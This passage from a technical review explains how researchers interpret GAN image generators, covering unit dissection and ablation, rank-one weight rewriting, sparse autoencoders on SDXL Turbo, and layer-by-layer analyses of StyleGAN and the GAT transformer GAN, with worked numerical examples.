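For the transformer design GAT, the evidence of disentanglement is still only visual. Hyun and colleagues applied two existing editing techniques to its latent space, and their example images changed smoothly and meaningfully. The argument that W need not be entangled also applies to GAT, but GAT's mapping network has only two layers. In Karras and colleagues' tests on faces, a two-layer mapping network had a worse separability score (6.25) than an eight-layer one (3.79).

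## Units, and tests of whether they cause what they match

Unlike a style channel, a unit has a separate value at every position, so researchers can compare its map of values with the places where objects appear. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units that match an object, then tested whether units help to produce it by forcing them off or on and checking whether the object disappeared or appeared.

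Their generators were variants of PGGAN trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, such as kitchens or churches. Since a layer's features determine the whole image, they must contain enough information to tell whether the image has a tree. Bau and colleagues wanted to know, more specifically, whether a small set of units controls the tree while the others have little effect on it.

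### Matching units to objects

The first stage compares each unit u with each class of object c:

1. Generate images and enlarge the unit's map r_u to the size of the image.
2. Mark the positions where the map exceeds a threshold t.
3. Run a segmentation network, which marks the pixels s_c(x) that belong to class c in image x. The network covers 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials.
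4. Divide the area that both have marked by the area that at least one has marked.

The result is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

The arrow stands for the enlargement. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold that made the marked area most informative about the object.

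Suppose there are two small images of 16 cells each. In the first, the unit is active in 5 cells and trees cover 6, with 4 cells in common, so the union is 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 cells. The second image has no trees, but the unit is active in 1 cell. Over both images, the IoU is (4 + 0)/(7 + 1) = 0.5. Activity in an image without trees therefore lowers the score, as does activity outside the trees in an image that has them.

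A unit counted as a match if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and it agreed with the segmentation on more than 75% of pixels. These thresholds are low enough that an unrelated unit can pass by chance. If a class and an unrelated unit each cover a random tenth of the picture, they overlap on 1% of it and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053 and agreement on 82% of pixels.

A check against human labels was more reassuring. Crowdworkers described each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator after seeing the images in which it was most active. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method labeled 154 of these units, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. Some of the other units may have had no clear meaning, or a meaning that one word could not express.

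The best matches scored well above the threshold. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewpoint. Usually, more than one unit matched the same type of object. In one layer of the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas.

What the units matched depended heavily on the depth of the layer. In the first of the living-room generator's 14 internal layers, almost no units matched anything, apart from two that loosely followed the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a similar peak for objects and parts in a kitchen generator, whose layer 5 had 19 units that matched whole objects, 41 that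 matched parts, 6 that matched colours and 1 that matched a material. In an image classifier, by contrast, the last convolutional layer matched the most kinds of object.

The number of matches also depended on how the generator was built and trained. *GAN Dissection* compared three versions of PGGAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images increased the variety of objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%. Normalising the generator's features at each position then increased the number of matching units by 19%. Image quality improved at each step, so the better generators in this small comparison also had more units that people could label.

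### Switching units off and on

A match is only a correlation, so the second stage changes the units directly. Let U be a set of units and P a set of positions. Ablation sets those units to 0 at those positions, which gives the image x_a. Insertion sets them to constants k, their average values where the object normally appears, and gives the image x_i. The average causal effect of the units on class c is

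$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Suppose forcing the units on at a position puts a tree there 30% of the time, and forcing them off leaves a tree there 4% of the time. The effect is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. To compare rare and common objects, Bau and colleagues divided the effect by the fraction of positions the object normally covers. If trees normally cover 10% of positions, the result is 0.26 / 0.10 = 2.6.

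Most objects depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to force it. They adjusted the weights to maximise the causal effect, with a penalty for large weights, and kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

In the church generator, ablating 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels and left the buildings in place. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in plausible walls. This is good evidence that the units help cause trees to appear, and it suggests that the generator can complete a building without those units.

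In conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were equally hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggested that the generator had learned to treat some objects as optional and others as essential, because a conference room nearly always has chairs. Alternatively, more than 20 units may produce the chairs. Every ablated set had the same number of units, so the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

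Insertion showed how much a unit's effect depends on its surroundings. Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at one position in images of churches. A door often appeared if the position was on a wall, and especially if there was already a window there, and its size, angle and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced no door. It still affected the next few layers, but by the last layers its effect was much weaker than near a building. So these units encourage a door, and other features determine whether one appears and what it looks like.

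A unit that clearly matches an object can still be far from a perfect predictor of it. In the 2020 kitchen generator, one unit predicted whether an image contained a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some images had windows even though the unit was inactive, so the generator has other ways to make them.

### Units behind faulty images

Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each of 512 units, and in about ten minutes found 20 units associated with obvious faults in the images. Ablating these units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the same work, reports a similar improvement in FID, from 52.87 to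 32.11.

The FID scores cover 10,000 images chosen because the faulty units were highly active in them, so the average over ordinary images would probably improve less. Still, the random comparison shows that the choice of units mattered. Bau and colleagues also tried to automate the choice by computing a separate FID for the images in which each unit was most active. Half of the 20 worst units by this measure were also on the list that people had made.

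Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, searched for such units without human labels, real photographs or a second network. They noticed that neurons (single positions in a unit's map) in a faulty region were often active only for a small range of latent codes. To measure this, they moved along one coordinate of z in both directions until the neuron's activation reached zero, or until they reached a fixed limit. If p_r and p_l are the stopping points on the right and left, and s_r and s_l are the average slopes towards them, the curvature is

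$$C=\frac{s_r-s_l}{p_r-p_l}$$

Suppose the activation is 4 at the starting code. If it falls to zero after 2 steps in either direction, the slopes are −2 and 2, and the curvature is (−2 − 2)/4 = −1. If it takes 20 steps, the curvature is only −0.01. Jeong and colleagues averaged the curvature over all the coordinates of z, then combined the neurons in a layer to score each image.

They scored 10,000 images from each of seven generators and picked out the 1,000 that the method found most suspect. They then partially ablated 100 high-curvature units, weakening them instead of switching them off. A separate realism score, which compares each image with real photographs, gave these results (higher is better):

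| Generator | Random images | Suspect images | Suspect images after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN bedrooms | 1.028 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| PGGAN churches | 1.036 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
| PGGAN faces | 1.076 | 1.011 | 1.018 |
| StyleGAN2 cars | 1.066 | 1.044 | 1.061 |
| StyleGAN2 cats | 1.048 | 1.027 | 1.047 |
| StyleGAN2 horses | 1.056 | 1.053 | 1.054 |
| StyleGAN2 faces | 1.075 | 1.069 | 1.097 |

The suspect images scored below average for every generator, although the gap for horses was within the margin of error. Ablation raised the score in five cases and lowered it in two, bedrooms and churches, where the faults were often severe. High curvature is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't reliably identify units whose removal would repair an image.

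### Rewriting a rule in the weights

Ablation changes a generator's activity while it makes an image. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed the weights instead, so that every later image would follow a new rule. It treated one layer as an associative memory, which returns a stored value when it receives a key. The key is the list of features at one position before the layer, and the value is the small patch of features that the layer produces from it. In a generator of church images, similar keys appear at the tops of towers in different images. Changing the value for those keys should therefore change all the towers.

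For a purely linear layer, v = Wk. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer normally receives, and let the columns of V be their values. The aim is to give one key k\* a new value v\* while disturbing the others as little as possible:

$$\min_{W}\lVert V-WK\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Wk_*=v_*$$

Without the constraint, the solution is the original matrix W₀, which satisfies W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constraint adds a term Λk\*ᵀ to the right-hand side, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Writing C = KKᵀ, subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives

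$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, the simplest kind of non-zero matrix, and mathematicians call it a rank-one update. The row depends only on the key and on the statistics of all the keys. The column Λ depends on the new value as well. Any other key k receives this fraction of the change:

$$\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

For example, if C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0), a position with the key (0.2, 0.9) receives a fifth of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) receives none.

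Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the row from this formula and found Λ by gradient descent. Some edits used several rows, which makes the update low-rank instead of rank-one. A user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places to show where the rule should apply. The update then takes about eight seconds.

They compared the method with ordinary retraining on 10,000 images from a StyleGAN2 church model. One edit replaced domes with spires, and the other with trees. The table shows the share of dome pixels that changed to the intended class and the unwanted change elsewhere in the image (measured by LPIPS).

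| Method | Spires: changed | Spires: unwanted | Trees: changed | Trees: unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted update | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, no restriction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

The restricted update was more effective and did much less damage than retraining all the weights, which mostly fitted the example without learning a general rule. However, the StyleGAN2 tests used strong truncation (ψ = 0.5), so they provide little evidence about unusual churches.

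A test on watermarks compared the new method, a rank-one update, with ablating units. The church model sometimes produced text like that on stock photographs. Out of 1,000 images, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. Ablating the 30 most relevant units removed all the text in the middle but left 6 cases at the bottom. Ablating 60 left 4 cases and began to damage the buildings. The rank-one update removed the text from both places with little other change. At least in this layer, a single direction across many units isolated the watermarks better than any tested set of whole units.

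Bau and colleagues also reversed a rule that linked distant objects. In a PGGAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall brightened the reflections on a table. They collected 15 pairs of images with and without bright windows, swapped the bright and dim reflections in the targets, and looked for a rank-one change that would reproduce the swap. After the edit, adding a window made the reflections dimmer.

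These edits show some understanding of the generator because they rely on a correct prediction. If similar keys mark similar places, changing the value for one key should affect the same kind of object in unedited images. In a horse model, pasting a hat onto one horse produced hats on horses in many poses, although the training photographs showed no horses wearing hats.

An edit can work even if nobody knows how the original rule worked. In the kitchen experiment, the researchers ran an optimiser on every layer and used the one that gave the best result, layer 6. This shows that changing layer 6 is enough to reverse the reflections, but not that the generator stores its knowledge of reflections there, since the edit might counteract something computed elsewhere. The method also doesn't require knowing what most of the layer's features mean.

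*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) later adapted rank-one editing to image classifiers, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still builds on it. One such edit helps a classifier recognise cars with wooden wheels.

### Is a single unit the right piece to study?

The watermark result raises the possibility that the parts of the representation that people can name are directions across several units. Units are convenient to study because the network's architecture already separates them, but training doesn't require each one to have a single meaning. A unit that is active for several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one of the living-room units may be an example. People labelled it "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, while the automatic method, which used 1,000 images, labelled it "ceiling".

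A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several of them. Suppose a layer with two units represents dogs as (1, 0), trees as (0, 1) and windows as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is then active for both dogs and windows, although the three directions are distinct. The pattern (0.7, 0.7) could also come from a faint dog and a faint tree together, but if most features are absent from most images, a single window is the simpler explanation.

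A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such directions. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective:

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x)\rVert_1\Big]$$

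The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder, which researchers can add to the activations to switch the feature on. Training uses no labels, so researchers still have to work out what each feature means.

### Units shared with other vision models

Another way to find meaningful units is to look for ones that several networks learned independently. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for them in three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five networks that analyse images. The researchers generated 1,600 images with a GAN, passed them through the other networks, and measured how strongly each pair of units correlated over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. After grouping units with similar activation maps,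 they typically found around 50 shared concepts per dataset.

The matching units responded to heads, hands and fish, as well as contours, shading and the colour red. Matching units across networks needs no labels, whereas *GAN Dissection* could find only what its segmentation network had a label for. A pattern found in networks with different purposes is less likely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still be a correlation that the networks share. In one image of a dog with its mouth closed, the matching units in StyleGAN-XL and another network were both active where the tongue would normally be.

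The shared units also helped with inversion. Matching their maps in StyleGAN-XL, as well as the overall appearance of a photograph, improved LPIPS from 0.48 to 0.46, or to 0.44 when the units came from a comparison with CLIP alone. The evidence that these units cause what they match is weaker. The researchers found that changing them directly, as in *GAN Dissection*, produced visible faults in large GANs trained on diverse images, so they instead chose a target map, such as one with the "beer" unit switched off, and adjusted z until the generator produced something close to it. The beer disappeared from the glass, but changing z affects every unit in the generator, so other units may have removed it.

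This is a serious limitation for very large GANs. The clearest results in *GAN Dissection* came from generators that each produced one type of scene, and changing units directly evidently worked less well in generators with more varied output. *Rosetta Neurons* does not report how often such changes failed, or whether ablating a different set of units would have helped.

The same approach failed on diffusion models in 2023. The researchers suspected that the partly finished image the model receives at every step influenced the result more than any single unit did. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, succeeded with diffusion models that need only one step. They compared generators of up to 4 billion parameters with image-analysis networks of up to 5 billion. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number raised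 to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that are shared would fall to about 40% of its earlier value.

The shared neurons also became easier to interpret as the networks grew, while the others became harder. Dravid and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5.4 judge whether each neuron's top 20 images had one feature in common. They tested only the image-analysis networks, not GANs, so the trend may not hold for GAN generators.

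### Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo

No one appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on the features of a GAN. The closest work is on SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image from a prompt in one step. Its developers trained it as a faster copy of Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model that needs many steps, partly with an adversarial loss. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the four SDXL Turbo transformer blocks that most affect the image.

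Researchers ran 1.5 million prompts through an image-generating model and recorded what each block added to the activations at every position of a 16×16 grid. This gave them 384 million examples per block for training autoencoders. The best autoencoders had 5,120 features and used up to 160 at each position. Adding a feature's direction to the activations in a chosen region changed that part of the image.

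To test the features, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise but with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They transferred the most relevant features from the second image to the first, then used CLIP to check whether the result was closer to the second prompt and LPIPS to check whether the image had changed too much. They repeated the test with ordinary neurons, and with a simpler method that transferred all the activations in the region.

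The sparse features gave the best compromise in eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was removing an object, because the object sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing. Features from one late block were most useful for changing colour, material, background and style, and those from another for most other edits.

These results show that the features affect the image and are more useful units for editing than neurons. They don't show that each feature has a clear meaning, because an edit could transfer 160 of them at once. Transferring all the activations was also highly effective, and edits with sparse features came closer to matching it as the number of features increased. The tests used 20 to 47 image pairs for each kind of edit, all checked by hand to make sure the relevant objects were visible.

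*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) compares channels and sparse features more directly, by searching for images that strongly activate a single channel or feature in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The sparse features gave clearer pictures, including human figures, roses and cables. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and fur, but the training images that activated it most were all of animals, so it may represent animals in general. The evidence is a set of selected examples that the researchers judged themselves.

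Like a GAN, SDXL Turbo can make an image in one pass and was trained partly against a discriminator. But its input is a grid of noise and a text prompt rather than the short latent code a typical GAN uses, and it can refine an image over up to four steps. Most importantly, its training started from the weights of a diffusion model that had already learned to make images.

The sparse features probably came from that earlier model too, because Surkov and colleagues' autoencoders also worked on the original multi-step Stable Diffusion XL without further training. This would be surprising if the adversarial loss had created the features. The experiment shows that sparse autoencoders can work on a one-step image generator, but it provides little evidence about what adversarial training produces from scratch.

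GAT would be a natural model to test this on. Its blocks add updates to a running total, as those in SDXL Turbo do, so researchers could train sparse autoencoders on the updates in much the same way. They would also avoid a complication in many-step diffusion models, where a feature may play different roles at different steps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) examines this complication.

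## What each layer contributes to the image

Researchers often describe GANs as working from coarse to fine, with early layers fixing the layout of an image and later layers adding detail. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes StyleGAN's early layers as setting pose and shape, and its later layers as determining colour and fine detail. Research on units is consistent with this description, since PGGAN's middle layers had the most units that matched objects, while units for edges and colours appeared in later layers.

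The coarse-to-fine description of a generator can mean that changing the input to an early layer changes the layout, that early layers contribute a fair amount to the image, or that the generator makes a rough picture and then refines it. One of these claims can be true without the others. There is good evidence that the early inputs of StyleGAN control layout, but researchers have since found generators whose early layers contributed almost nothing, and others whose intermediate images were poor drafts of the final one.

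### Style mixing in StyleGAN

Style mixing combines two generated faces, A and B. Karras and colleagues computed a vector w for each face, then gave B's vector to some of StyleGAN's 18 layers and A's vector to the rest. The result depended on which layers received B's vector:

| Layers that received B's vector | What the new face took from B | What it kept from A |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 and 8×8 (4 layers) | Pose, face shape, general hairstyle, glasses | Colours, lighting, finer facial features |
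| 16×16 and 32×32 (4 layers) | Smaller facial features, hairstyle, eyes open or closed | Pose, general face shape, glasses |
| 64×64 to 1024×1024 (10 layers) | Colour scheme and very fine texture | Most other properties |

The effects of the random noise that StyleGAN adds after each convolution follow a similar pattern. Noise in the layers up to 32×32 produced large curls of hair and larger features in the background. Noise in the layers from 64×64 upwards produced finer curls and skin pores.

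Some of this order comes from the architecture. One cell of the 4×4 grid corresponds to 256×256 pixels of the final image, so the first layers are poorly suited to placing individual pores. The training method also encourages this order. For most training images, Karras and colleagues used two random codes and switched from one to the other at a random layer. This technique, called mixing regularization, stops the generator from depending on neighbouring layers receiving related styles.

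To test the regularization, Karras and colleagues mixed up to four codes in each image. Without it, FID rose from 4.42 with one code to 8.22 with two and 17.41 with four. When 90% of the training images used mixed codes, the scores were 4.40, 5.11 and 9.03. They take this as a sign that the styles had become more localised. The evidence is indirect, because FID measures whether the mixtures look realistic, not which layer controls what.

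Mixing regularization does not seem necessary, however. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* trains GigaGAN without it, and the example images still combine the coarse style of one sample with the fine style of another, even when the styles come from different prompts.

### Layout, objects and colour in generated rooms

Style mixing shows what changes, but people have to describe the changes by eye. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) used classifiers to measure each layer's effect. Their main model was a 14-layer StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They looked for four kinds of property: layout, the objects typical of a type of room, attributes such as indoor lighting, and colour scheme. They defined layout narrowly, as how far to the left or right of the image's centre two walls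 met.

Yang and colleagues found a direction n_i for each property with InterFaceGAN's method, using the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images. They then moved 1,000 new codes along it and calculated

$$\Delta s_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(F_i(G(z^k+\lambda n_i))-F_i(G(z^k)),\,0\big)$$

F_i is the classifier's score for property i, K is the number of images, and the step λ is 2. The layer-by-layer test used the same procedure on the styles of individual layers instead of z.

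The maximum in the formula counts every decrease as zero, so random changes can look like a modest effect. If an edit raised the score by 0.2 in half the images and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, Δs would be 0.1 rather than 0. But random changes alone would not explain why layout responded most in layers 1–2, objects in layers 3–6, attributes in layers 7–12 and colour in layers 13–14.

Yang and colleagues also asked 20 people to choose the best group of layers for changing each property, based on edits to 500 images. Their answers agreed well with the classifiers:

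| Layers chosen | For layout | For objects | For attributes | For colour scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3–6 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 7–12 | 0% | 0% | 85% | 25% |
| 13–14 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 75% |

(The published percentages for attributes add up to 95%.)

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of the layer separately from that of the direction. When they applied the directions for layout, objects, lighting and colour to only the first two layers, all four changed only the layout, and even the colour direction moved the walls. Applying the lighting direction to all 14 layers changed the furniture as well as the lighting, while applying it only to layers 7–12 brightened the room without changing the furniture.

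The middle layers could turn one type of room into another without moving the walls. When Yang and colleagues turned living rooms into bedrooms, sofas tended to become beds and pillows. When they then turned the bedrooms into dining rooms, beds became tables and chairs. Ceilings and floors mostly stayed the same, and a lamp could remain when a living room became a bedroom.

The study also illustrates why a successful probe is weak evidence. In the bedroom generator, even the least accurate boundary, for "railroad", separated its two groups with 72.3% accuracy, although bedrooms hardly vary in that property. Moving along the directions and scoring the new images filtered out such properties and kept ones that the generator could change, such as "wood" and "indoor lighting".

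There is less evidence for other designs. In a 12-layer BigGAN, attributes changed most when Yang and colleagues edited the last six layers, but they did not test layout or objects in that model. They could not run the layer-by-layer test on PGGAN because it takes in z only at its first layer. The layout result is also limited to indoor scenes, because their layout classifier needs walls.

### Detail that does not follow the layout

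Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) found in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* that StyleGAN2's coarse features mainly control whether finer features are present, and have much less control over their exact position. When the head moves in a generated face, the nose may not move exactly with it, nor the pores with the nose, as they should if the generator built the face from coarse to fine.

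One demonstration averaged many images generated from very similar codes. If the fur moved with the animal, small differences in position would blur it in the average. Much of the fur stayed sharp, so it must have stayed at the same pixels while the animal moved. The later layers were placing detail based partly on cues other than the animal's position, such as the image borders, the noise inputs and faint traces of the pixel grid left by enlarging the feature maps.

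StyleGAN3 removed these sources. To measure the improvement, the researchers shifted the generator's input and compared the result with a shifted copy of the original output. On a set of faces, the typical error in a colour value fell from about 15% of the full range, for an early version that still used most of StyleGAN2's design, to about 0.07% (reported as 63.01 decibels). FID changed little, from 5.14 for StyleGAN2 to 4.62. Two generators can therefore produce images of similar quality with quite different relations between coarse and fine features.

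### How much each resolution adds

One kind of contribution is easy to measure in StyleGAN2 because the generator enlarges the colour images from its tRGB layers, one per resolution, and adds them up. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues generated 1,024 images and calculated the standard deviation of the pixel values from each tRGB layer. They then divided each layer's standard deviation by the sum for all the layers.

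At the start of training, the low-resolution layers contributed most to the image. The higher resolutions then contributed more, as expected if training proceeds from coarse to fine detail. But the 1024×1024 layers still added little at the end, and the results looked like sharpened 512×512 images. Doubling the number of feature channels from 64×64 upwards made the highest resolution contribute much more and lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.84. So each resolution's contribution depended on the capacity of the layers and could not be reliably inferred from the network's output resolution.

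It is tempting to read the summed images as successive drafts. Park and Shin (2024), in *Rethinking Image Skip Connections in StyleGAN2*, explain why this is a mistake. A tRGB layer scales its features and applies a linear map, W, with no nonlinear step. For a generator with two resolutions, the final image is

$$I=\text{Up}(W_1^{T}f_1)+W_2^{T}f_2=\begin{pmatrix}W_1\\W_2\end{pmatrix}^{T}\begin{pmatrix}\text{Up}(f_1)\\f_2\end{pmatrix}$$

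where f₁ and f₂ are the scaled features and Up enlarges a map. The right-hand side enlarges the early features, stacks them on the later ones and applies a single linear map to the lot. For a 256×256 generator, that map turns 2,496 numbers per pixel into three colour values.

Suppose a pixel should have a value of 0.4. The coarse image could contribute 0.3 and the fine one 0.1, which would look like refinement, but they could also contribute 0.9 and −0.5. The discriminator receives only the sum, so it does not directly favour either solution. The same ambiguity affects the shares that Karras and colleagues measured, because large contributions can partly cancel. Those shares also leave out an early layer's indirect effect. A 4×4 layer may add almost no colour itself but still determine the layout through the features it passes on.

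In GigaGAN, the early layers seem to have had little effect on the image at first. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* reports that the values in the low-resolution layers stayed within a small range whatever the prompt. The fix was to have the generator output images at five sizes, from 4×4 to 64×64, and train the discriminator to judge each one. In a test on a smaller version, this raised the score for how well images matched their prompts from 0.280 to 0.300 and barely changed FID (from 14.88 to 14.92).

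### Idle blocks in GAT

GAT, the 2025 transformer GAN, had the same problem, and Hyun and colleagues examined it in more detail. GAT is a good test of the coarse-to-fine claim because all its blocks work on a grid of the same size, so if early blocks handle the layout, a smaller grid is not the reason.

In the block ablation, the researchers removed one block at a time by passing its input on unchanged. They then regenerated 10,000 images and used LPIPS to measure how different each one looked from the original. Without extra supervision, removing an early block changed the images only slightly, and most of the effect came from later blocks.

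An ablation can miss work that two blocks share. If either block can do the job alone, removing one has little effect, even though removing both would ruin the image. Hyun and colleagues therefore also looked at the features themselves, using 64 images from each ImageNet category. Their two measures can be written as

$$S_{\text{block}}(l)=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_{l-1,p},\,h_{l,p})\big],\qquad S_z(l)=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_{l,p}(z),\,h_{l,p}(z'))\big]$$

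Here h_{l,p} is the list of features at position p after block l, and both averages run over positions and images. The first measure compares a block's input with its output. The second compares the features that two different latent codes, z and z′, produce for the same category.

Suppose the features at one position are (10, 0). If the block adds (0, 1), the cosine similarity between input and output is 0.995, so the block has barely changed their direction. If it adds (0, 10), the similarity is 0.71. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a block that doubled every feature would still have a similarity of 1.

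Without the extra supervision, both measures were close to 1 in the early blocks, meaning that these blocks hardly changed the direction of their input and produced nearly the same features whatever the latent code. Shared work is an unlikely explanation for the ablation result, because blocks whose output barely depends on the latent code can't much affect how one image of a dog differs from another.

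Hyun and colleagues trace the problem to the training signal. A diffusion model is trained to produce something useful at every step, but a GAN's discriminator normally evaluates only the final image. If the last few blocks are enough to fool the discriminator, training does little to make the early ones contribute. In GAT every block receives w directly, so the late blocks can get information about z without the early ones.

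Pictures of the features showed that structure still emerged from coarse to fine in this version of GAT, roughly as is commonly claimed. But it started much later in the network, and the early blocks did not set the layout.

### Activating the early blocks with noise

The remedy in GAT is the noisy supervision of its four outputs. Before the discriminator receives output x̂_k, the training procedure mixes it with random noise ε:

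$$y_k=p_k\,\hat x_k+q_k\,\epsilon,\qquad q_k=\sqrt{1-p_k^2},\qquad p=(0.125,\;0.25,\;0.5,\;1)$$

Here y_k is what the discriminator receives, and p_k and q_k are the strengths of the picture and the noise. Real images are mixed with noise in the same way, with one photograph appearing at all four noise levels. For the first output, the noise has a strength of √(1 − 0.125²) = 0.99, about eight times that of the picture. This hides small details, but larger shapes survive because noise averages out over an area. Over an 8×8 patch of the grid, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of eight, which makes it about as strong as a shape that fills the patch. The discriminator can therefore tell whether the first output has plausible large shapes, but it gets very little information about texture.

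With this supervision, both similarity measures fell noticeably in the early blocks. Ablating an early block now had the largest effect, and the effect declined with depth, apart from a jump at the final block. FID was better throughout training than without supervision. Shrinking the early outputs instead of adding noise led to a worse FID than no supervision, perhaps because the discriminator gave too much weight to whether the different sizes matched.

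The ablation shows how much the image changes, but not what kind of change each block makes. A large LPIPS distance could mean that the dog has turned round or that its fur looks wrong. Early blocks also have more blocks after them, so an unusual input has more chances to cause errors in later blocks. The result is good evidence that the early blocks had become active, but weaker evidence that they had specialised in layout.

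All these measurements come from small models. Hyun and colleagues measured similarity in GAT-S, whose generator has 29 million parameters, and ran the block ablation on a variant with twice as many blocks. GAT-XL's generator is about 20 times the size of GAT-S's. GigaGAN's idle layers suggest that the problem also occurs in larger networks, but the block-by-block pattern in GAT-XL could differ.

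### CAT: are the intermediate images drafts?

A generator supervised at several depths produces a series of images that look increasingly finished. In their May 2026 paper on CAT, Hyun and colleagues argue that these images need not be stages of one picture. They examined the common method in which the discriminator judges each image separately, at its own resolution. An early image might show a plausible dog facing left and the next a plausible dog facing right, and both would pass because each only has to resemble some real photograph. The later stage also starts from the generator's internal features rather than the earlier image, so nothing in the design requires it to keep the dog's pose.

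To test this, they trained a GAT-style generator with four outputs. They resized the outputs to grids of 4×4, 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32, and blocked the discriminator from comparing one size with another. Let x_k be the image at stage k, enlarged to full size where necessary, and let x_K be the final image. The three measures are

$$\delta_k=\frac{\lVert x_K-x_k\rVert}{\lVert x_K\rVert},\qquad R_k=\frac{\lVert x_{k+1}-x_k\rVert}{\lVert x_K\rVert},\qquad A_k=\cos(x_{k+1}-x_k,\;x_K-x_k)$$

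The discrepancy δ is the distance from an intermediate image to the final one. The rewriting R is the size of the change from one stage to the next. The alignment A is 1 if that change points straight at the final image and 0 if it is at right angles to the remaining difference.

Take images with only two pixels. The final image is (3, 4), which has length 5, and an early image is (3, 0). The remaining difference is (0, 4), so the discrepancy is 4/5 = 0.8. The next stage could go in either of these directions:

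| Next image | Change | Rewriting | Alignment | New discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0) | (−4, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 1.13 |

The image (3, 2) is a better draft. The image (−1, 0) involves twice as much rewriting and ends up further from the final picture than before. At the last step, the next image is the final one, so the alignment is always 1 and the rewriting equals the discrepancy. A change in the wrong direction can therefore show up only at earlier steps.

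In the trained generator, discrepancy and rewriting were often above 0.8, and alignment was low. For comparison, an intermediate image made up entirely of zeros would have a discrepancy of exactly 1. (The images here are grids of VAE numbers, so zero does not mean black.)

An early image can have a high discrepancy even if it shows the same picture as the final image. A 4×4 image cannot contain fine detail, so even a perfect small copy of the final image would differ from it. If the copy kept 36% of the final image's squared length and lost the rest as detail, the discrepancy would be √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

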